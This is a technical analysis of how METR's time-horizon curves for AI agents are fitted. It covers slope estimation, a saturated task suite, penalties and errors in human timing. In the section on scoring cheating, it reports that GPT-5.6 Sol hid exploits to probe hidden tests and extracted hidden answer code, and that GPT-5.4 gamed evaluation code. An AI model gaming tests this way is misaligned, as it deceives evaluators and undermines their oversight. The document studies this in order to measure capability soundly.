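All four curves became shallower, three of them considerably, and their 50% horizons grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.2. For GPT-5, the change is almost entirely on long tasks. Its two fitted curves both predict about 90% success on 15-minute tasks, but on eight-hour tasks they predict 18% with TH1.0 and 37% with TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern, with 22% and 40% on eight-hour tasks. The suites differ most at these lengths, since METR more than doubled the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more.

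Zhao gives no intervals for β, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is noise. If the standard error of each slope is between 12% and 21%, as estimated earlier, a change of 15% or 20% could easily be due to chance, and even 28% might be. The four results are also weaker evidence than four independent ones, because the agents attempted the same new tasks. The two datasets differ in their runs as well as their tasks, and only 1,707 of the 24,008 runs in TH1.1 are in both.

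The same caution applies to the drop in the share of agents with β above 1. Zhao's fits to the two suites cover different agents, with many more early ones in TH1.0. Many slopes are also close to 1, so a modest flattening can move several of them below 1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.996 in TH1.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, the only agent above 1 in TH1.1, has a slope of 1.007.

A handful of tasks at one length can have a similar effect. The previous section gave an example: without the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40% and its curve became steeper. Barry's comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, in his note for METR, shows which tasks were responsible:

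| Public RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune GPT-2 as a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Build a program around GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best model size and training length from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 passed these four tasks 97% of the time on average, whereas its fitted curve predicts about 56% at eight hours. Unexpected successes on long tasks raise the right-hand side of the curve, which makes it shallower and moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 4% of its RE-Bench runs, whereas its curve predicts about 13% at that length. The extra failures had the opposite effect and made the curve look steeper.

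For most other agents, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. The 80% horizon changes more, and for many recent agents it falls. A lower 80% horizon with a similar 50% horizon means a shallower curve, so leaving out these tasks probably flattened the curves of several agents, even though it steepened the curve of Opus 4.6. Barry points out that RE-Bench tasks are mostly about optimization, and that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization in general.

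## What happens to the slope when agents outgrow the task suite?

A handful of RE-Bench tasks could move Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by hours because METR's suite has so few harder tasks. The longest task takes people 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks an agent can solve and harder ones it can't to bracket its ability. A suite is saturated when it has too few tasks hard enough for the best agents to fail.

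### The missing half of the curve

An agent with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, close to the estimates for Opus 4.6, would still succeed at 37% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. Its success rate would fall to 10% only at about 470 hours, nearly twelve working weeks. The fall from 50% to 10% spans 5.3 doublings of task length, and the suite covers only 1.3 of them. The estimates of the horizon and the slope must therefore both come mainly from tasks at which the agent usually succeeds.

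On those tasks, a shallow curve with a long horizon looks much like a steeper curve with a shorter one:

| Human time | β = 0.45, horizon 21 hours | β = 0.6, horizon 12 hours | β = 0.8, horizon 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 88% | 91% | 94% |
| 2.2 hours | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 61% | 56% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 46% | 37% | 25% |
| 300 hours (no tasks) | 23% | 13% | 5% |

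Up to eight hours, neighboring curves differ by only a few percentage points. The curves cross at 2.2 hours because that is the center of this agent's data, the average log task length weighted by p(1 − p). For the agent in the earlier illustration, the center coincided with the horizon, so an error in β did not shift the horizon. Here the horizon is about two and a half doublings above the center. The fit extrapolates over that distance, so any error in the slope shifts the horizon.

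The next table compares the two agents, again with a β of 0.6 and evenly spread tasks. Each cell gives the result for 228 independent tasks, then for 79 independent families.

| | Horizon of 5.5 minutes | Horizon of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Relative standard error of β | 12%, 21% | 18%, 31% |
| 95% interval for the horizon, as a factor in each direction | 1.8, 2.7 | 2.6, 5.0 |
| Correlation between the errors in β and in log horizon | 0 | −0.65 |

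With 79 families, the 95% interval for β runs from 0.23 to 0.97, which corresponds to transition widths from 27 doublings down to 6.6. The interval is wide enough to include nearly every slope reported for a METR agent.

The real data show the same trade-off. The figures from Barry's shared-slope fit for METR imply a common β of about 0.84 and a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. Fitted with its own slope of 0.59, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours.

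### Failures on easy tasks

When a suite has too few tasks that are hard for the agent, failures on very easy tasks strongly influence the slope. This is because logistic regression heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. If an agent occasionally fails a one-minute task through carelessness, making the whole curve shallower can reduce this penalty and improve the fit. Failures on many very long tasks would limit this flattening, but a saturated suite has few such tasks.

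Barry tested this by altering the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered agent is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, which implies that β rose from 0.59 to at least 0.9. The same change did not greatly affect any other agent's 50% horizon, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to outgrowing the suite.

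The low slope of Opus 4.6 is therefore poor evidence that the best agents' success is starting to fall more gradually as tasks get longer. Much of the shallowness comes from slips on tasks of a few seconds or minutes, which are little evidence of how its success declines between 10-hour and 100-hour tasks.

### When no finite estimate exists

In extreme cases, the fit has no finite solution. Suppose an agent passes every task up to four hours long and fails every task of six hours or more. Among curves that cross 50% between those lengths, a steeper one always makes these results more probable, so the best β is infinite and the curve becomes a vertical step. Statisticians call this complete separation. The data still place the horizon between four and six hours, but they put no upper limit on the slope. A small suite can produce this pattern by chance when the true slope is moderate, so the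 pattern does not prove that the agent has a sharp threshold.

If an agent passes every task, neither the slope nor the horizon can be estimated. With any positive slope, lengthening the horizon always brings the curve closer to a perfect fit. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem on the private HCAST tasks, because they passed none of them.

On a saturated suite, the agent is more likely to fail a few tasks, but to fail long ones hardly more often than short ones. The fitted β is then close to zero and the curve is almost flat. If the curve starts at 95%, it may not fall to 50% until tasks are thousands of hours long, and if β is exactly zero it never does.

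Even if these extremes don't occur in the full suite, they may occur in some of METR's bootstrap resamples. If all of an agent's failures on long tasks come from three of the 79 task families, about 5% of resamples will contain none of those three. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of resamples exceed, so resamples with no failures on long tasks could determine it.

### Penalized fitting

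A common remedy for separation is to subtract from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows with the square of β. This keeps the best β finite even when successes and failures separate completely. But the penalty biases β towards zero for every agent, including those with enough data to do without it, and most strongly where the data are weakest. It also doesn't help estimate the horizon of an agent that passes every task, because it limits only the slope.

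The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 was of this kind, but METR had included it by mistake. Its code maximized ten times the weighted log-likelihood minus β², instead of the log-likelihood alone. The penalty flattened every curve, which raised the 50% horizons of strong agents and lowered those of weak agents. This happened because a curve pivots around the center of its data as it flattens. That center is below a strong agent's horizon, while most of the informative tasks for a weak agent are longer than its horizon. The 80% horizons generally fell.

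To correct this, METR raised the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible. Earlier agents' 50% horizons changed less than those of recent agents, but their 80% horizons changed more. Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper predates the correction, so the slopes of 0.8 to 1 implied by its horizons are slightly too low.

Pulling slopes towards their average, as Barry did in his prediction tests, also prevents an infinite β, without flattening every curve. But for an agent at the ceiling, the shared slope that predicted best in those tests comes largely from weaker agents' results. It may give a better horizon estimate, but it can't show whether this agent's success falls more sharply or more gradually than theirs.

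### Why the upper limits are so high

The formula for the 80% horizon shows how a poorly known slope affects the upper limit. Suppose the data firmly establish that an agent succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then 8 · 4^(1/β) hours:

| β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 hours |
| 1 | 32 hours |
| 0.6 | 81 hours |
| 0.3 | 813 hours |
| 0.2 | 8,192 hours |

Halving β squares the factor by which the horizon exceeds eight hours. A steeper curve lowers the horizon, but never below eight hours. Underestimating β therefore shifts the horizon much more than overestimating it by the same amount, so the interval for the horizon extends much further upwards than downwards.

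*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the published interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which extends a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the task suite being nearly saturated. The calculation for an agent with a 12-hour horizon gives similar figures. If success at the center of the data stays at 73%, the two ends of the interval for β put the horizon at about 8 and 31 hours with 228 independent tasks, and at about 6 and 170 hours with 79 independent families.

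Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee adds that the apparent acceleration in horizons in early 2026 may be a statistical artifact, because nobody can tell how much better Opus 4.6 is than its predecessors.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR estimated the agent's 50% horizon to be at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview is closer to the suite's ceiling. A steeper fitted curve could explain this, since it would reach 50% sooner and require less extrapolation. But the narrower interval doesn't make the measurement more trustworthy, because the bootstrap can only resample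 the tasks METR has, and none of them takes longer than 30 hours.

### How to score cheating

With so few failures on long tasks, the result can depend on what counts as a failure. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public agent it had tested with its standard ReAct software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

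METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work and 380 times the length of the longest task in the suite. An agent doesn't have to be extraordinary to get such a number. The agent in the example, which succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks, would get it with a β of 0.19.

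Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and it probably biases the result. If an agent cheats mostly on tasks it could not have solved honestly, discarding these runs removes mainly failures from the hard end of the curve, which makes the curve too shallow and the horizon too long. Counting them as failures has the opposite bias whenever the agent could have solved the task without cheating. The true horizon could then lie anywhere in the wide range between the first two estimates, and the slope is at least as uncertain.

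METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also notes that the prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often an agent cheats, so part of the problem may lie in the test.

Missed cheating is another source of error. According to METR's results page, AI models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. A cheating run that escapes this process counts as a success, and on one of the longest tasks it could noticeably flatten the curve.

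How cheating is scored seems to have mattered less for GPT-5.4, an earlier agent with a shorter horizon. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, gives its horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference may be due to GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often.

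### Longer tasks

More runs of the existing tasks can't supply the missing half of the curve, which requires tasks long enough for the best agents to fail. METR published a new round of measurements of public AI models on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the updated suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Citing The Information, he says that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. This account is second-hand, but a horizon of about 40 hours would exceed the longest task in TH1.1.

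Very long tasks would improve the slope estimate the most, and even a few would help considerably. For the 12-hour agent with β = 0.6, adding ten unrelated 200-hour tasks to the 79 families would reduce the relative error in β from 31% to 23%. The same reduction would take about 60 new families if their tasks were spread over the existing range of lengths. But METR is least likely to have measured human times for tasks this long, because having a skilled person complete each of the ten once would take 2,000 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the timed attempts behind TH1.0.

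## How do errors in human completion times change the slope?

METR's human completion times are least certain for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 rated at eight hours or more, METR measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. The logistic fit treats every recorded time as exact. If a task recorded as eight hours actually takes three, the fit places the agent's result at the wrong point on the time axis, and enough of these errors change the slope.

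### How noisy the times are

METR calls the people it times baseliners and their attempts baselines. It takes the geometric mean of the successful baselines' times, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, so one very slow attempt has limited influence. For tasks without a usable baseline, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time partly from similar tasks and from informal test runs by people checking that the task worked.

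In a March 2026 note for METR, Barry measured the noise in human completion times. He assumed that each successful attempt takes the task's true length multiplied by a random log-normal factor, and used tasks with several successful attempts to find how widely that factor varies. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. To measure the error in researchers' estimates, he used tasks that were estimated first and had successful baselines later. About 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4.

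In natural-log units, the error in a task's recorded human time has a standard deviation of 0.78 if the time comes from one attempt and 1.05 if it is an estimate. Averaging n attempts reduces the 0.78 to 0.78/√n. With three successful attempts it is 0.45, which puts 80% of recorded times within a factor of about 1.8 of the true time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calculates an average of roughly three successful baselines per HCAST task in TH1.0 by dividing 286 baselines by 97 tasks. The average is closer to four without the 21 tasks that had only estimates.

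The figure for estimates is less certain. Barry could check estimates only on tasks that somebody completed, but METR also uses estimates for tasks that nobody completed, whose times are probably harder to judge. In an online comment, Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks, only 60% of estimates came within a factor of 3 of the baseliners' average, which would mean a standard deviation of about 1.3. Tomas Korenblit refitted METR's data with an allowance for errors in human times. Raising his assumed noise for estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 changed his results little, but he was studying the growth of horizons over time, which is much less sensitive to this noise than β is.

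### Why random errors flatten the curve

Measurement error is classical when the recorded log time w equals the true log time x plus an error e that is independent of x. Timed attempts fit this model well, since a baseliner may happen to be quick or slow on any task.

Classical error spreads the recorded task lengths over a wider range than the true ones, because some long tasks look even longer and some short tasks even shorter. The agent's results don't change, so the same fall in success covers a wider range, and the fitted curve is shallower than the true one.

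A linear approximation shows by how much. Let the agent's log-odds be y = a − βx, and let x and e have variances τ² and σ². A least-squares line of y against w has a slope equal to the covariance of y and w divided by the variance of w. Because e is unrelated to x, the covariance is −βτ², and the variance of w is τ² + σ². The steepness of the fitted line is therefore

fitted β = β · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

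The fraction is called the attenuation factor. It depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of task lengths, so the same errors reduce the fitted slope far more in a narrow suite than in a wide one. If true log lengths lie evenly over a range of width L, their variance is L²/12. The variance is 11.2 for METR's full range of 1 second to 30 hours, but only 0.96 for tasks of 1 to 30 hours. The table shows the estimate that a true β of 1 would give in each case.

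| Source of the human times | Tasks of 1 second to 30 hours | Tasks of 1 to 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three successful baselines per task | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| One successful baseline per task | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Researchers' estimates | 0.91 | 0.47 |

Over the whole suite, errors in human completion times flatten the slope by less than the sampling error. But most tasks of several hours have estimated times, so someone looking for a threshold by fitting a curve only to those tasks could easily find a slope half as steep as the real one.

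A logistic curve flattens for a second reason. Tasks with the same recorded length have different true lengths, so their success rate is an average over different points of the true curve. Averaging an S-shaped curve over a range makes it less steep. If v is the variance of true log length among tasks with the same recorded length, this averaging multiplies the slope by about 1/√(1 + 0.35β²v). With estimated times over the full range, the slope falls by a further 14% if β is 1, and 35% if β is 2.

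Errors in completion times flatten steep curves more than shallow ones, which limits how steep any fitted curve can be. Suppose an agent passed every task below a certain true length and failed every task above it. With estimated times, its fitted β over the full range would be only about 1.5, meaning that the transition from passing to failing would span four doublings of task length. With three baselines per task, β would be about 3.7 and the transition would span 1.7 doublings.

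METR's fitted slopes are mostly between 0.6 and 1.1, below both limits. Noise of the size Barry found therefore can't turn a perfect threshold into the curves METR observes, but real differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length might. Even if every human time were an estimate, a fitted slope of 0.8 would correspond to a true slope of only about 1.

Errors in human completion times are easy to confuse with differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss estimates the size of these differences and warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treats human times as known. Barry suggests in the discussion under the post that some of the variation Moss found is noise in the estimated times.

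### The longest tasks

When lengths are evenly distributed, the first kind of flattening happens mostly near the ends of the range. In the middle, a task recorded as one hour is about as likely to really take more than an hour as less. At the top, there are few longer tasks, so most of the errors come from shorter tasks whose recorded times are too long. Barry therefore expects most of METR's longest recorded times to be too long.

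If tasks' true lengths are evenly distributed up to 30 hours, with none longer, and all recorded times are estimates, tasks recorded as 30 hours would typically take about 13 hours. Tasks recorded as 8 hours would typically take 6.5. A 3.75-fold difference in recorded time would then correspond to a 2-fold difference in true time, so the curve would look about half as steep there as it really is.

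Errors in human completion times matter most for the strongest agents, because their success rate declines among the longest tasks in the suite. Errors in those tasks' times also make the agents' 50% horizons too long, because an agent gets credit for 30 hours on tasks that really take 13. Barry found that noise in the human times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for agents before Claude Opus 4.5.

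As a simple check, Barry capped the recorded human completion times at eight hours and refitted the curves. The 50% horizons of recent agents fell by 10% to 15%, with less effect on older agents and on 80% horizons. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 had not changed, its β would have risen from 0.59 to about 0.63. Some agents' horizons stayed above eight hours even with the cap, so Barry concludes that wildly exaggerated times for a few long tasks do not explain these long horizons. However, the cap can't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six, so the full effect of noise could be larger.

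### Why the confidence intervals miss this

METR's bootstrap keeps each task's recorded time fixed, so the resampled tasks have the same timing errors and every resampled curve is about as flattened as the original. The interval shows how much the flattened slope would vary with a different choice of tasks. Adding more tasks with equally noisy times would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

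Witkin makes a similar point about the horizons, and adds that nobody could calculate proper intervals for the human times, because the baseliners came mainly from the professional networks of METR's staff and many of them did several tasks. He overstates the problem of one person doing several tasks, since a statistical model can include a speed for each baseliner and estimate how much it matters. Unrepresentative recruitment is harder to fix, because intervals calculated from these baseliners' times don't measure how long other people would have taken.

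Kwa and colleagues tested how noisy human completion times affect their forecast of when agents will reach a one-month horizon. They multiplied every task's time by a random factor drawn from the observed variation between baseliners. This shows how much the forecast moves when the times change, but it does not remove the flattening caused by errors already in the data, and the added noise causes more flattening.

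### When the true time varies around the recorded one

Berkson error does not attenuate the slope in this way. With this kind of error, the true value is the recorded value plus noise that is independent of the recorded value. The RE-Bench tasks are a likely example, since their true lengths presumably vary around the eight hours that METR assigns to all of them. An expert whose estimates are right on average would also produce Berkson error. Some tasks the expert puts at eight hours might take four and others sixteen, but they would average eight on the log scale.

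Suppose a task's true length is x = w + u, where w is the recorded length and the error u is unrelated to w. The log-odds of success are then a − βw − βu. The −βu term adds scatter around a line whose steepness is still β, so the linear approximation gives no attenuation. In a logistic model, averaging over different true lengths still flattens the slope somewhat, but the 50% horizon stays about the same.

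The distinction between classical and Berkson error matters most for researchers' estimates, which supply the completion times for most of the long tasks and could have either kind of error or a mixture. Barry models their error as classical. METR could test this by regressing log baseline time on log estimate for the tasks that have both an estimate and later baselines. Pure Berkson error would give a slope of 1, and classical error would give a shallower slope. The test would again cover only tasks that somebody completed.

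Results from Zhao offer an indirect hint. He compares how often a single run succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed, and measures the distance between the two curves in doublings of task length. Classical error multiplies this distance by one over the attenuation factor, making it too large, while Berkson error does not change it. On TH1.1 the median distance is 0.78 doublings for tasks with baselines and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Greater classical error in the estimated times could explain the difference, but the two groups also contain different kinds of tasks, and Zhao could fit only 13 agents on the estimated tasks, compared with 20 on the others. He lists measurement error and the mix of tasks as possible explanations without choosing between them.

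### Estimating the effect by adding more noise

Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded times, but anyone can add more and see what happens. A method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, makes use of this. Barry applied it as follows:

1. Multiply the recorded times by random factors, so that the noise has a known amount of extra variance. He created 200 such datasets for each amount, using his estimates of the noise for baselines and estimated times, and left the SWAA times unchanged.
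2. Fit the success curve to every dataset and record the horizons.
3. Fit a trend to the horizons as the extra noise increases. Barry used an exponential one.
4. Extend the trend backwards. If one unit of extra noise equals the amount already in the data, minus one unit corresponds to no noise at all.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon falls by 36% and the 80% horizon rises by 9%. The two horizons move closer together, so the curve becomes steeper:

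| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied β | Transition width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, as recorded | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.59 | 10.7 |
| All tasks, after SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.77 | 8.2 |
| Private tasks only, as recorded | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 0.65 | 9.7 |
| Private tasks only, after SIMEX | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.84 | 7.6 |

In both cases, β rises by nearly a third. This is much more than the attenuation formula gives for the whole suite, presumably because the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on long tasks with estimated times. The corrected slopes are close to the common slope of about 0.84 from Barry's shared-slope fit. The unusually low β of Opus 4.6 may therefore be due more to errors in METR's human times than to Opus 4.6 itself.

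The previous section offered another explanation for the low slope, failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, but timing errors may account for some of those failures. A task that really takes an hour but is recorded as taking ten minutes will look like an easy task that the agent inexplicably fails. Barry gives this as the reason noise lowers the 80% horizon, since the fit is more sensitive to long tasks recorded as too short than to short tasks recorded as too long. He found the effect on 80% horizons across all agents, so their true curves are probably steeper too. The two corrections may partly fix the same problem, so adding them together could count some of it twice.

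When Barry applied SIMEX to the shared-slope fit, the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 both fell by 6%, so the common slope did not change. This may be because he kept the slope fixed while adding noise. Refitting the slope each time would probably flatten it a little.

The corrected figures are very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contain raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 0% to 150% (95% range). For frontier agents in general, Barry can't rule out that the true 50% horizon is 0% to 60% below the recorded one, or that the true 80% horizon is 0% to 50% above its recorded value. For Opus 4.6, the two extremes correspond to β values of 0.59 and about 1.4.

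Zhao's more basic objection is that SIMEX assumes the errors are classical, but its output can't confirm this. Adding noise to the recorded times produces classical error whatever kind of error they already had, so the curve flattens with each addition and the extrapolation always produces a correction. If the original errors are Berkson, SIMEX corrects for attenuation that never happened.

Zhao calculates that SIMEX over-corrects the distance between his one-run and two-run curves by 5.5% if the noise is as large as that of a single baseline, and by 9.9% if it is as large as that of an estimate. The over-correction would be larger over a narrow range of task lengths, for the same reason that attenuation is. The agents' results and the recorded times also aren't enough to determine how large the errors are, so that information has to come from other data, such as repeated baselines.

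The results for Opus 4.6 depend considerably on which of the two kinds of error is assumed. If all the errors were Berkson, its 50% horizon would stay near 12 hours, and its true β would be at most about 0.64 rather than 0.77. Since some METR times come from baselines and others from estimates, the truth may well lie between the two cases.

### Errors that stretch or shrink the time scale

Human times can also be systematically wrong, and the effect on β then depends on whether the error changes with task length. Suppose the recorded time is c · t^g, where t is the true time and c and g are constants. Its logarithm is ln c + g ln t. The constant c shifts the curve along the log-time axis and multiplies every horizon by c, but it does not change β. The exponent g stretches or shrinks the axis, so the fitted slope is β/g.

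| Error in the recorded times | g | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks too long or too short by the same factor | 1 | Correct |
| Long tasks too short | Below 1 | Too steep |
| Short tasks too long | Below 1 | Too steep |
| Short tasks too short | Above 1 | Too shallow |

Many complaints about METR's human times concern c. Witkin objects that METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. According to METR's results page, its times are probably longer than experts would take for equivalent work in their own jobs, because baseliners know less about the context. Kwa's January 2026 note for METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. If any of these effects inflates every task's time by the same proportion, β doesn't change.

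Dropping failed baselines probably affects long tasks more than short ones. In TH1.0, 286 of the 558 baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and the success rate on longer tasks was often below half. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures because many had causes that don't apply to AI agents, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. The payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

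Some of the failures, however, must reflect the difficulty of the task. If someone works for five hours without finishing, the task would have taken that person more than five hours. Survival analysis, which handles durations known only to exceed some value, could use this information. According to Kwa's note, using it would increase the recorded times. If a 16-hour task is recorded as 8 hours and one-minute tasks are recorded correctly, the fitted slope over that range is about 11% too steep. Dropping failures therefore works against the flattening caused by random errors.

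Kwa and colleagues think METR's times for long tasks may be too short because they exclude failed baselines, whereas Barry thinks most of the longest times are too long because of noise. Barry's concern seems more important for TH1.1, where nearly all of the longest tasks have estimated times rather than times from successful baselines. But if researchers based those estimates on similar tasks with baselines, the estimates could include the selection bias from those baselines.

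The choice of whom to time can change both c and g. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. The agents' success rates were close to those predicted from the contractors' times and lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the agents failed it in all of about 30 runs.

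A constant factor of ten between contractor and maintainer times would not change β, but the factor varied. Three issues that took maintainers 5 minutes took contractors between 69 and 93 minutes, while one that took a maintainer 20 minutes took a contractor 113. A fourfold difference for maintainers was only about a 1.4-fold difference for contractors, who needed a long time to orient themselves even on the easiest issues. On these figures, a curve plotted against contractor times would be about four times as steep as the same curve plotted against maintainer times. Four issues are far too few for a reliable estimate, especially as the contractor's solution to the 20-minute issue scored only 0.25 out of 1.

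SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from public repositories, shows the same pattern. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues converted "under 15 minutes" to 3.9 minutes and "1 to 4 hours" to 120 minutes, and had contractors attempt six of the tasks. The four tasks annotated as under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The two longer ones averaged 132 minutes, close to the annotation. The two groups therefore differed 31-fold in annotated time but only fourfold in contractor time, so a curve plotted against the annotations would be only 40% as steep as one plotted against contractor times. Again, six tasks are enough to establish the direction of the effect at best.

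Both comparisons suggest that times from people who already know the code would give shallower curves than METR's. Witkin expects times from experts to make the curve steeper. He argues that very short tasks can't become much shorter, but long ones might take someone with the right expertise far less time, which would compress the range of task lengths. Both effects could occur if familiarity with the code saves the most on tasks of a few minutes to an hour, where reading and setup take up much of the time, and specialist skill saves the most on tasks of many hours. METR's comparisons with maintainers and annotators include no task that took a contractor longer than about three hours, so they cannot test Witkin's claim about long tasks.

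## Can the data tell one curve shape from another?

The previous sections measured steepness with β, a property of the logistic curve. Several other falling curves fit METR's results about as well, and on most of them the steepness changes with task length. We can compare the curves by their local slope, which is the fall in log-odds per unit of natural log time at a given task length. On a logistic curve, the local slope equals β everywhere. On an exponential decay curve, it is 1 for very short tasks, 1.4 at the 50% horizon and 3 at four times the horizon. A logistic fit to results that follow exponential decay would return an average of these local slopes, and that average would depend on the task lengths in the suite.

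### The main alternatives

In these formulas, p is the probability of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon.

- **Logistic:** p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). On a log-time axis, the curve is symmetrical around the horizon.
- **Exponential decay:** p = 2^(−t/h). Doubling the task length squares the success rate. The formula has no slope parameter, so the transition from 90% to 10% always takes 4.4 doublings.
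- **Weibull:** p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ). If κ is 1, this is exponential decay. A smaller κ stretches the transition to 4.4/κ doublings.
- **Cauchy:** p = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(b · ln(h/t)), where b sets the steepness. Both tails are extremely thick, so the agent keeps failing some very short tasks and solving some very long ones.
- **Logistic with a reliability ceiling:** p = 0.995/(1 + (t/h)^β). Success never exceeds 99.5%, however short the task. The 50% horizon is very slightly below h.

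Non-parametric methods, such as rolling averages and local regression, assume no formula for the curve. They follow the results where the suite has enough tasks but give little guidance outside that range.

The table shows what each curve's formula implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. Every curve also has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, except exponential decay, which has no second parameter to adjust.

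| Shape | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon | Length at 10% success | Transition width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 39 min | 8.9 min | 104 s | 6.6 h | 4.4 |
| Weibull (κ = 0.82) | 30 min | 5.0 min | 41 s | 8.7 h | 5.4 |
| Logistic (β = 1) | 30 min | 6.3 min | 73 s | 18 h | 6.3 |
| Logistic with ceiling | 30 min | 5.9 min | 39 s | 18 h | 6.3 |
| Cauchy | 30 min | 12 s | under a nanosecond | 44 h | 8.9 |

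Even if we knew the 50% and 80% horizons exactly, the transition width could be anywhere from 5.4 to 8.9 doublings. The estimated steepness of the average curve therefore depends partly on which formula the analyst picks.

The parameters κ and β are also easy to confuse. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 is as steep at its horizon as a logistic curve with β = 0.83, so agents whose logistic slopes are close to 1 should have a κ well below 1.

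### The half-life model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) made exponential decay a serious candidate for the curve's shape. Ord used the hazard rate from survival analysis, which here is the chance that an agent fails during the next minute of a task if it has not failed already, with task length measured by the time a human would need. If the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

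If a long task were a chain of steps, each with the same independent chance of an unrecoverable error, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, agents' 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after their 50% horizon did.

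Ord's evidence was fairly informal. He drew exponential curves over METR's published plots for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as the logistic ones, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred exponential decay because it is simpler, and called for a proper statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, exponential decay predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

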